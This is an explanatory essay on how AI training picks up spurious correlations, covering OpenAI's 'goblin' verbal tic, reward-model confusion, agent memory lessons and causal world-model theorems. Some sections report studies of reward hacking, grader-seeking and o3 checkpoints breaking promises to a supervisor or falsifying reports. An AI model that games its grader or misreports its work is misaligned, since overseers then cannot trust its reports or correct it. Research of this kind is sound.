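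Correct rewards were clearly better than the alternatives on the 2025 AIME problems. With correct rewards, the share of answers containing code rose at first but then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words, whereas random rewards kept increasing the use of code. A score on one familiar test can hide this difference. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends testing new methods on several model families and using random or otherwise uninformative rewards as a control.

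Such a gain may not even require training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model with a good prompt. In one test, Shao and colleagues put a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text before each problem. With this text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B without reinforcement learning solved 68.8% of MATH-500, about two points less than after training on random rewards. Not every irrelevant text had this effect.

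## How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

A reward meant to encourage one style of writing can also encourage habits its designers did not intend. OpenAI traced a case of this in ChatGPT in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, its models used more and more metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. According to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), users reported phrases such as "sensible little goblin" and a remark that ovens are "filthy little goblins".

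*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the text needs at that point. A model that writes many fantasy stories will mention goblins often, so word counts alone can't identify a tic. Identifying one requires comparing the model's text with other text written for similar purposes and readers.

### Tracing the word to a reward

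After GPT-5.1 came out, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check. ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI was not especially alarmed by this at the time.

Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they occurred. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called Nerdy added a system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation) telling the model to be a playful and wise mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as responses without that prompt. The request for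 playfulness explains part of this, but not why the word became more common from one model to the next.

OpenAI suspected that personality training was amplifying the habit. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with these words higher. It did so in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, compared with about half if the words were unrelated to the score. Comparing answers to the same task matters because all answers to a task that invites goblins, such as writing a fairy tale, might score well whether or not they contain these words.

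OpenAI did not publish how much higher the scores were. But even a small difference can have a large effect if training standardizes scores within a group of answers, as GRPO does. Suppose three answers score 0.70 and a fourth, with a goblin in it, scores 0.72. The average is 0.705 and the standard deviation is about 0.0087, so the goblin answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. OpenAI has not disclosed whether its method standardizes scores this way.

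### How the habit reached other responses

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the mentions came from responses without that prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model used the words during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to responses without the prompt.

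A simple mechanism could produce equal proportional increases. A language model computes its token probabilities from scores, and adding 1.1 to a rare word's score roughly triples its probability in any context, whether that was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. So if training raised the word's score everywhere, the word would spread to ordinary conversations but remain far more common under the Nerdy prompt, as it did. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a setup for studying such transfer directly, in which a model learns a goblin habit under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and is compared under other prompts, including the opening of the Nerdy prompt, random characters and no prompt.

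The habit could also spread through the training data. Developers often use a model's own answers for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. In the loop OpenAI describes, training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention creatures. The model then mentions creatures more often, and some of these answers become fine-tuning examples. A model trained on them uses the words more readily, even without the Nerdy prompt or its reward. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

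Whether such a loop keeps growing depends on how much of the data the model wrote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use the word in 1 of 10,000 answers, that reinforcement learning triples its rate in each generation of models, and that fine-tuning makes a model use the word as often as its examples do. The first generation learns only from human answers. The table gives mentions per 10,000 answers:

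| Generation | 20% of later examples are model-written | 40% of later examples are model-written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 11.7 |

With 20%, the rate levels off at 6 uses per 10,000 answers. With 40%, it grows by more than a fifth each generation, because three times 40% is 1.2. If the developer removed the reward after the third generation in the right-hand column, the fourth would still use the word 3.9 times per 10,000 answers, almost four times as often as people do. To get rid of the habit at once, the developer would also have to remove the old answers from the data.

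OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creatures, and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI employees noticed this as soon as they tested it in Codex, so the company added an instruction not to talk about such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

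### Comparisons and interventions

Most of the evidence for OpenAI's explanation comes from comparisons in which several things varied at once:

| Step | Kind of evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions before and after GPT-5.1 | Comparison | The models differed in many ways |
| Nerdy responses and all others | Comparison | Users chose the personality, and may have asked different questions |
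| Answers to the same task with and without a creature word | Comparison | The answers may have differed in more than the word |
| Mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt | Intervention on the prompt | Nobody reported a training run without the Nerdy reward |
| Retiring the personality | Intervention on the prompt | Mentions fell, but the reward's role was not at issue |
| Removing the reward and filtering the data | Intervention on training | OpenAI made both changes, so a later drop could come from either |
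| Telling Codex to avoid creatures | Intervention on the prompt | The model may keep the habit and only suppress it |

The comparison of answers to the same task is the strongest evidence, but it has the same weakness as the asthma rule. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness, so it might have scored those answers higher for their jokes rather than for the word "goblin". OpenAI could test this by replacing "little goblin" with "little nuisance" in an answer and scoring it again. It reported no such test, though Wang and colleagues did something similar with KataGo when they changed one or two stones to break a ring.

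Whether the reward favored the word "goblin" itself or playfulness matters little for how the word spread, because training raises the probability of everything in a well-scored answer. But it does matter for the repair. Fixing the scorer would be enough if the reward favored the word itself, but if it favored playfulness, a similar reward might spread some other playful expression that nobody is filtering.

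### A correct belief about a faulty reward

Under the Nerdy prompt, the model acted as if mentioning creatures went with a higher score, and in most datasets it did. In Skinner's account of accidental reinforcement, a pigeon credits a movement that had no effect, but this reward was not accidental. Yudkowsky's argument holds here within its limits, since training moved the model toward an accurate picture of what was rewarded. The error was in the reward, which measured something other than what OpenAI wanted.

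Outside the Nerdy prompt, the habit looks more like a superstition. The Nerdy reward did not apply there, so using the word gained the model nothing, and if no other reward penalized it, *L* was close to zero. The habit did not show up as a drop in test scores or a spike in the training metrics. OpenAI found out because users and employees got tired of seeing goblins in the answers.

### Reward models that learn a correlate

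Many rewards come from a reward model, a model trained to score outputs, whose scores then serve as the reward. People compare pairs of outputs, and training adjusts the reward model *r* so that it predicts their choices:

*P*(B preferred to A) = *e*^*r*(B) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B))

A reward model can learn a correlate of what people prefer, just as the driving policy learned the brake light. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that it can happen even when the comparisons are plentiful and correct. They used three simulated robot tasks with a known true reward, which let them label 52,326 pairs of attempts automatically. They then trained one policy on the reward model's scores and another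 on the true reward:

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success when trained on its scores | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the worse policy higher, so that policy had learned what it was trained to do, as ChatGPT had.

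Nearly all the attempts in the feeding robot's data approached the mouth from the front, so the data could not separate "close to the mouth" from "as far back as possible". Suppose the true reward is minus the distance between spoon and mouth in centimeters, while the learned reward keeps rising by 1 for each centimeter the spoon moves back. Both rewards are −1 for an attempt that ends 1 centimeter in front of the mouth and −2 for one that ends 2 centimeters in front, and both give a 73% chance that a person prefers the closer one. For an attempt that ends 3 centimeters behind the mouth, the true reward is −3 and the learned one is +3. The chance that a person prefers this attempt to the one that ended 1 centimeter in front is 12% by the true reward and 98% by the learned one. The trained robot moved the spoon toward and even behind the person's head.

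The error *e* from the first section was nearly zero in the comparisons, but training then led the policy to cases where the two rewards differ. This resembles the adversary that found KataGo's rings, except that here nobody fed the failures back into training. Tien and colleagues tried that in a preliminary experiment, spending 50 rounds labeling new attempts by the latest policy, adding them to the data and continuing training. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. They also found that accuracy on held-out comparisons was a bad guide to the policy's performance, since some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

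How closely the goblin case fits this pattern is uncertain. Mother Jones attributes the rewards to rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention human rankings, and the Nerdy scorer may have been a language model with written instructions. Still, a scorer that gives the more playful of two answers a higher score nearly every time could pass any ordinary test while also favoring answers that mention goblins.

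### Pursuing the task or the grader's approval

A model could pick up the goblin habit without representing anything about its training. A more capable one might instead learn to work out what is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its outputs. The two would behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward hacking means getting reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* could get as much reward on coding problems by writing a test function that never fails as by solving them, and it could learn to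 do this without any idea of a grader.

Højmark and colleagues change what a model believes about its grader and test whether its behavior changes to match. One way to do this is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, which sometimes works. When a user asked for a random odd number and stray metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones, a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 answered 4. But models often recognize such statements as a test and then do what they think the testers want.

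The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, written as if a claim were true. The documents described what someone prefers but not how AI models behave, so a model could not copy the behavior from them. In early trials, it did not matter much whose preference the documents described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

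To prevent this, the final version sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a coding style *f*, such as double quotation marks, while users prefer the alternative. Another copy learns the reverse:

grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers it and users don't − rate of *f* when users prefer it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers also replaced users with OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, and compared these parties with each other.

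They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users and the leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. The version trained to please the grader favored it over users by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers blame the version rather than the method, because the original model already favored the grader and this version had learned its new preference least well. That is plausible, but the check still partly failed in a case where the right answer was known.

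They also tested two models that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat on coding tests. The grader gap for one coding style, averaged over the three opposing parties, rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b learned the cheating more strongly.

### Promises that depend on the grader

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favor of the grader grew from early to late in training, whichever party the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, though they should also have grown if later checkpoints had merely absorbed the documents better. The rise was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

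Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
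| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewards finishing, which suggests that it already acted as if finishing was what counted. The 9% looks like honesty, but it depends on a belief about the grader that someone could change again. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, gave the same pattern.

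This addresses the question that the CoinRun experiments left open, whether an agent wants the reward or just the end of the level. The intervention changes the belief but not the task, so a model that pursues the task itself should not respond to it. But a gap could arise whether the model values approval for its own sake or seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. The evidence for growth over training comes from a single run of one model family, on mostly short tasks, and fine-tuning on the documents might have changed more than the belief.

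A grader gap of zero would be harder to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and even then models often failed to use the planted belief in more complex tasks. In the online discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of them expects that fake documents may stop working on models that are better at noticing false information. A model with no grader gap might then be pursuing the intended task, or it might not have believed the documents.

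## Which correlations the training of a frontier language model breaks

A CoinRun agent learned to look for the coin after researchers moved it in only 2% of the training levels. A frontier language model, one of the most capable of its time, trains on far more varied material, so its training breaks many more correlations. Its developers first train it to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and finally apply reinforcement learning with rewards from reward models and from programs that check its answers. After training, the model may also use tools, such as a program that runs code, and keep notes between sessions.

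The intervention rate *e* is specific to each correlation, so a single count of interventions for each training stage would mean little. The same body of text may contain reports of thousands of aspirin trials and none of a rare operation. Measuring *e* would require choosing a correlation, finding the training cases that involve it, and marking those in which the correlate varies independently of the cause. The CoinRun researchers could do this because they generated the levels. For most of a language model's training text, researchers can identify who intervened and on what, but can only roughly estimate how often.

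### Experiments that other people report

During pretraining, the model predicts the next token of existing text. Its predictions don't change the text, so it makes no interventions of its own, but many of the people who wrote the text did. A report of a trial that randomly assigned patients to intensive care would supply the comparison missing from the hospital records in the asthma example. A mechanic's post about replacing one cable and seeing the fault disappear also describes an intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that observations almost never determine the effects of interventions, but a model can still learn causes from text because text also describes interventions. Text contains conclusions too, so a model can learn that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous without working it out.

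However, people report only the experiments they were able and willing to run, and training rewards the model for predicting what they wrote, whether or not it is true. A model trained only on Babylonian court records would learn that innocent people survive the river ordeal. Training would not correct this belief, because the law counted everyone who survived as innocent, so no record would contradict it.

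Other correlations concern the text itself. If careful writers both check their facts and spell correctly, good spelling will accompany truth, with care as the confounder. Nobody assigns spelling mistakes to web pages at random, so the correlation breaks only where the training data happens to include an expert's accurate but misspelled page or a well-spelled hoax.

### A model's own words as evidence

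What people write depends on what they know. This correlation weakens as soon as a model starts to write, because the model may produce the same words without the knowledge. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that trains on recordings of the expert can't see where the prize is, but it correctly learns that the box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose a box itself, it can only guess. It still predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it opens:

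*P*(prize | box 1 opened) = 1, but *P*(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

In the recordings, the location of the prize influences both the expert's choice and the outcome. The model's guess doesn't depend on the location, so it is an intervention, but the model mistakenly treats it as another observation of the expert. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The delusion can persist despite evidence against it. In another of their examples, a gambler faces five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model has learned from an expert who knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss alone should lower the probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to 8%. But the model also treats its own choice as evidence of what the expert knew, and the expert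 is six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it is the best. Together, the loss and the choice raise the probability to 33%. After a second loss on the same machine, it reaches 50%.

Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds in which the model made this mistake. In two of them it settled on a wrong machine, and in one of these it played that machine 19 times and won only five times. In three runs where the model treated its past choices as interventions, it ended up playing the best machine most of the time. The brain may avoid a similar mistake by sending a copy of each motor command to the senses, which some researchers think is why people can't tickle themselves.

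The same problem arises when a language model continues its own text as though someone better informed had written it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that lacks the information to name a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". The name is then part of the text from which the model predicts its next words. In text written by people, the stated author is usually the real one, so the model may continue as though Maxwell wrote the paper and add more false details.

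A larger model or more text of the same kind would not remove this error, because the model predicts human text correctly and goes wrong only when it generates text itself. But the error is small when the model can see what the writer would have known. If the user has pasted in the title page, the name on it outweighs any guess the model makes. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible in many domains, but they expect it to matter where the text is ambiguous and the model can't gather more information.

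### Demonstrations and the model's own outputs

In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, which is behavioral cloning applied to text. If the people who wrote the examples relied on information that isn't in the model's input, the examples have the same kind of confounder as the recordings of the expert with the boxes.

Ortega and colleagues explain why recordings alone can't remove it. Suppose the recorded expert opened box 1 and the model, in training, chooses box 2. The recording doesn't show what the expert would have done after choosing box 2. Another recording that starts with box 2 won't help, since the expert chose box 2 there because the prize was in it. Even a data set that contained every possible sequence would have this gap.

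An expert who knows the hidden fact does help if, after each of the model's own choices, the expert reveals what the right choice would have been. The model then learns how experts act in situations its own guesses have produced. DAgger queries the expert in a similar way, but to correct for situations the expert never visited. It becomes less useful as the model gets better at predicting the expert, whereas a hidden fact biases the model however well it predicts.

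Developers also train models on the models' own outputs. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model which trains again on text it generated will only confirm its delusions, and the goblin feedback loop in ChatGPT amplified a habit in a similar way. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated training on a model's own actions removes the delusions when the training data include the results of those actions, so the two claims are compatible. In their example, a stock trader knows whether each stock will rise or fall and always makes a profit. A model that imitates the trader without this knowledge predicts a profit from every trade. Training on its own trades without the results does not correct this prediction. If the data include the results, the model learns that half of its trades lose money.

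Training with results also corrects a related error, in which a model acts as though someone less skilled will make its later decisions. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Suppose a model trains on the games of people who choose at random, and developers then ask it to play as the winners did. Most random players who started with a diamond went on to spoil the sequence, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. The model therefore usually starts with a heart too, although it would have played the diamonds perfectly. If it then trains on its own games, including the results, its play improves with each round:

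| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model trained on the random players | 33% | 67% |
| Model after one round on its own games | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |

The figures assume that the model learns each round's games perfectly. Douglas and colleagues demonstrated both errors, and their repair, in small sequence models that played simple games. They suggest that the same mechanism helps explain why further training on its own outputs makes a language model a better assistant, but they did not test a language model.

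### Rewards for answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has this feedback built in. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and they differ because it samples its words at random. Since the problem is the same, its difficulty can't explain why one answer earned the reward and another did not. Shao and colleagues used 16 answers per problem in their experiments on random rewards.

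However, the model is trained on answers it generates itself, so a strong habit leaves it few alternatives to compare. Training on random rewards raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained computer code from 65% to 95.6%. If the rate were the same for every problem, all 16 answers in a group would contain code in about one group in a thousand before training and almost half of the groups after it. Whatever the rewards, those groups provide no evidence about whether words would have worked better than code. Strengthening a habit through training therefore makes it less likely that further training will correct it, as in the beekeeper experiments.

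Random sampling also varies only the answer, not the grader. If a program rewards code that passes its tests even when the code doesn't solve the problem, the model may learn that passing and solving differ, but the reward won't favor solving the problem unless someone changes the tests or reads the code.

When the reward comes from people's preferences, people compare whole answers, which can differ in many ways at once. A reward model therefore can't separate the effects of features that usually appear together, such as jokes and mentions of goblins, unless developers change only one of them in an answer and ask for a new judgement. The reward model also stays fixed while the policy learns to score well on it, until developers update it with new comparisons.

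### Whether models choose informative experiments

A model with tools can change one thing and see what happens, which the pneumonia researchers could not do. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models do this. Each model had a limited budget in a simulated business and had to find which variables directly affect an outcome, and by how much. It could buy observations or run experiments that set some variables to chosen values. The variables had random names, so the models couldn't rely on what they had read.

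Finding direct causes requires controlling other variables. Suppose each advertisement brings two more visitors to a shop, and each visitor adds 3 to sales. An experiment that changes only the advertising would find that each advertisement raises sales by 6, which makes advertising look like a direct cause. If the experimenter also holds the number of visitors fixed, advertising has no effect on sales. But if each advertisement also annoyed regular customers and directly reduced sales by 6, the two effects would cancel, and the first experiment would miss a direct cause.

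Liu and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 data from experiments that held the other variables fixed, and it identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases. It did so in 9 of 15 cases when the experiments let the other variables vary. But when the researchers showed it the whole causal diagram and asked it only to measure the strength of each effect, it ran no controlled experiments in 15 attempts.

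Raising the budget 125-fold increased the share of correct answers from 17% to 78%, though not because the models designed better experiments. Even with the largest budget, they ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of episodes, and with smaller budgets they ran none. Five-step written instructions led three models to run controlled experiments, which they had never done unprompted, but these models still did worse than stronger ones.

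Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of errors to how the models gathered evidence rather than how they interpreted it. Their scoring method contributes to this figure because it assigns each error to the earliest step that went wrong, and a model that never tests a variable can't misread the results. The comparison between 14 and 9 correct answers is better evidence, although it comes from one model and few cases.

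Agents do better at some kinds of experiment. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested whether they could find the part of a neural network that represents a given concept, such as the Portuguese language. The agents wrote contrasting examples and counterexamples to rule out parts that responded only to certain strings of letters. They did much worse at finding parts that change the network's output when turned up, which is the test of whether a part has a causal effect. Their overall score averaged 65.82, against 85.56 for an expert baseline. Both benchmarks test problems that a model must solve by experiment, so neither shows how much wide reading makes up for poor experiments on other problems.

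### Lessons that agents write for themselves

A model's weights normally don't change while people use it, so it loses what it learns in one session unless it makes a note. Many agents therefore write lessons from completed tasks into a memory that they read in later sessions. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether agents mistake chance outcomes for rules when they write such lessons.

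Nakayashiki created 256 recurring tasks, such as sending invoices, each with two tools that differed only in their reliability. The better tool had worked in 80% to 93% of several hundred earlier runs, and the worse one in 50% to 70%. Then an agent used the better tool and it failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run. A new session of the same model read the lesson and the complete record, and chose a tool for the next run.

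If a tool has worked in 270 of 300 runs, another failure should hardly matter, since it lowers the success rate only from 90% to 89.7%. But the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases with the lesson in memory, compared with 0.4% when the memory held an irrelevant note. In both conditions they had the same record and the same information about the failure.

Six of the 11 models clearly showed the effect, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. It was small or absent in the other five, all from Anthropic and OpenAI. The effect was about four times as large when the record had no information on whether failures were independent. A recent failure could then mean that the tool had broken down, so avoiding it was less clearly a mistake. Lessons from a lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect.

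Asking the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Instead telling it that it could say nothing needed to change lowered the rate to 3.1%. Nakayashiki studied one lesson that a model read once, so the results don't show how long the error would last. But an agent that always followed the lesson would stop using the better tool and get no more evidence about it, as in the hot stove effect.

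A case in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) suggests that such errors can last. Agents spent 30 hours in a game world and recorded what they learned in text files. One agent had written that it had to throw blocks to build a tower because it could not place them. It knew how to get blocks but was among the weakest builders in its group. When the researchers erased this belief from its file, its towers became significantly taller. Another agent never recorded how to jump onto platforms. It never got onto one, so its own experience gave it no reason to change the file.

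Memory can also preserve a correlation that was never causal. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives the example of a household agent that has to heat food. The kind of task determines both the right action, which is to go to the microwave, and which old notes the agent retrieves, which mention a microwave. The agent may learn to go there whenever its notes mention one, although the action is right because of the task, not the notes. In the paper's tests with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, a memory system called A-Mem raised accuracy on ordinary tasks from 51.9% to 76.3%. On tasks where an unrecorded common cause made notes misleading, it raised the share of reasoning that relied on the misleading pattern from 7.3% to 61.8%. A system that is good at finding relevant notes also finds the misleading ones, because it judges relevance by similarity.

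A model's own knowledge also doesn't reliably protect it from spurious correlations. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes a model whose memory linked "Tuesday" with doubling a number. Given an arithmetic problem that mentioned a Tuesday, the model worked out that the correct answer was 61, then doubled it anyway and answered 122.

Errors can multiply when an agent writes new lessons from runs that old lessons have shaped. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) therefore propose keeping only records of what the agent did and what happened, and working out new advice for each task. This gave the highest overall success rate of the memory designs they tested. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports an agent that became worse at the problems from which it had built its memory. Stopping the model from rewriting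 old entries recovered 6.8 points of its score. Doing this and also hiding the old entries while it wrote new ones recovered 26.8 points, which suggests that much of the damage came from old lessons influencing new ones.

Another remedy is to test a lesson before storing it. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), researchers ran an agent with and without a new lesson on similar tasks, tasks near the limits of the lesson's use, and older tasks. This comparison intervenes on the memory itself and can expose a lesson that helps in the case it came from but does harm elsewhere. Some harmful lessons became useful once the researchers limited them to a narrower set of situations.

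The table sets out what each stage varies:

| Stage | What varies independently of its usual causes | Who sets it | How often | What usually stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text | Treatments, parts and settings in reported experiments | The people who ran the experiments | Often for questions that are cheap to test, never for some others | The link between what people know and what they write |
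| Fine-tuning on examples | The model's own action, if an expert then corrects it | The model | Practically never in recorded examples | Whatever the expert knew and the example leaves out |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | The answer to a given problem | Random sampling | Several times per problem, but seldom for a habit the model nearly always follows | The checking program |
| Reward from preferences | The answer as a whole | Random sampling, or developers who edit answers | In every comparison, with many features changing together | The reward model, until developers collect new comparisons |
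| Use with tools and memory | Anything the tools can change | The model | As often as the model chooses, with controlled experiments in 0% to 15% of episodes in *Causal Discovery Bench* | The model's weights, and notes that nobody tests |

### What an agent that adapts must have learned

The table makes gaps easy to see, but a model may learn the causes without an intervention on every correlate. Some theorems support the view that capable agents generally do. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that does nearly as well as possible (has low regret) under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

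Their proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent bets on whether a lamp is on, and that the lamp lights up 80% of the time when someone switches it on. An observer tells the agent that someone has unscrewed the bulb with probability *q*, and has otherwise switched the lamp on. The agent should bet on "on" as long as 0.8 × (1 − *q*) is above 0.5, so it should change its bet when *q* reaches 0.375. If the observer sees the bet change there, they can calculate that *P*(lamp on | do(switch on)) is 0.8 without looking at the lamp.

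Suppose another agent thinks the switch has no effect and the lamp is on 60% of the time. It changes its bet when *q* reaches 0.167. When *q* is 0.25, it bets that the lamp is off, but the lamp is on 60% of the time, so it wins only 40% of its bets. An agent can have low regret for every value of *q* only if it has the right estimate of the switch's effect. The general proof uses many such mixtures to recover the whole causal diagram and its probabilities. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the recovered model is approximate and may be missing weak causal links.

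The theorem assumes that the agent does well when someone changes any variable in the environment, and under every mixture of such changes. It also assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred, though it still holds for an agent that does well without knowing this. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and the proof leaves out a set of finely tuned environments that has measure zero. The agent's decisions must also not affect the environment, which is true of someone who bets on a lamp but not of an agent that chops down trees. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

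The theorem applies to agents that already adapt well and does not show that training will produce one. Richens and Everitt point out that if the causes can't be inferred from the training data, an agent can't learn them and so can't become robust. The pneumonia model is an example. It failed when asthma patients stayed at home, so the theorem does not apply to it. Good performance under the changes an agent has met is weak evidence of how it will perform under a new one.

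Richens and Everitt expect the agent to have learned only part of the causal model if the set of changes is smaller. The theorem therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim only for beliefs about things that change.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that act on their environment. They consider goals that consist of up to *n* steps in a given order, and an agent whose chance of reaching any such goal is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. Someone who knows only how this agent acts for different goals can work out the probability *P* that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

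√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

The maximum error shrinks as the agent masters longer goals. If *δ* is 0.1 and *n* is 51, the error for an event with a probability of 50% is at most about 11 percentage points. Raising *n* to 501 lowers that limit to about 3 points. For an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the limit at *n* = 501 is about 0.2 percentage points, twice the event's probability, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still perform this well. Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn rare transitions.

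Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. Richens and colleagues construct one whose choices are optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities cannot be inferred from its behavior. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its action therefore needs no model of the world. This matters for training that scores a single answer and ignores what happens afterwards, although a model that has to write a long answer may still need to plan within it.

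The result also requires an agent to have less causal knowledge than Richens and Everitt's result does. An agent can pursue new goals in a familiar environment without knowing which of two things that always change together causes the other. It needs to know this only when somebody changes the environment. A model that handles many different requests may therefore still be wrong about some causes.

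In an experiment, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate world model even from an agent that failed completely at some goals. The agent was trained on random actions in an environment with 20 states, so each action was independent of its usual causes. Recorded human behavior lacks this independence. The 2025 proof also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes both assumptions, though the recovered model is less accurate when the agent acts at random.

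How much an agent must learn still depends on its goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves similar results for several kinds of internal structure and adds that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals".

### Delays and high stakes

Reinforcement learning needs a score before it can change the model, so it favors tasks with quick results. Suppose an agent's repair to a program passes every test today but makes the program impossible to maintain in three years. If each repair is scored within an hour, this agent gets the same reward as one that passes the same tests with durable code. Developers could simulate the three years, but the agent would then learn what causes trouble in the simulation, which may differ from what causes it in real programs.

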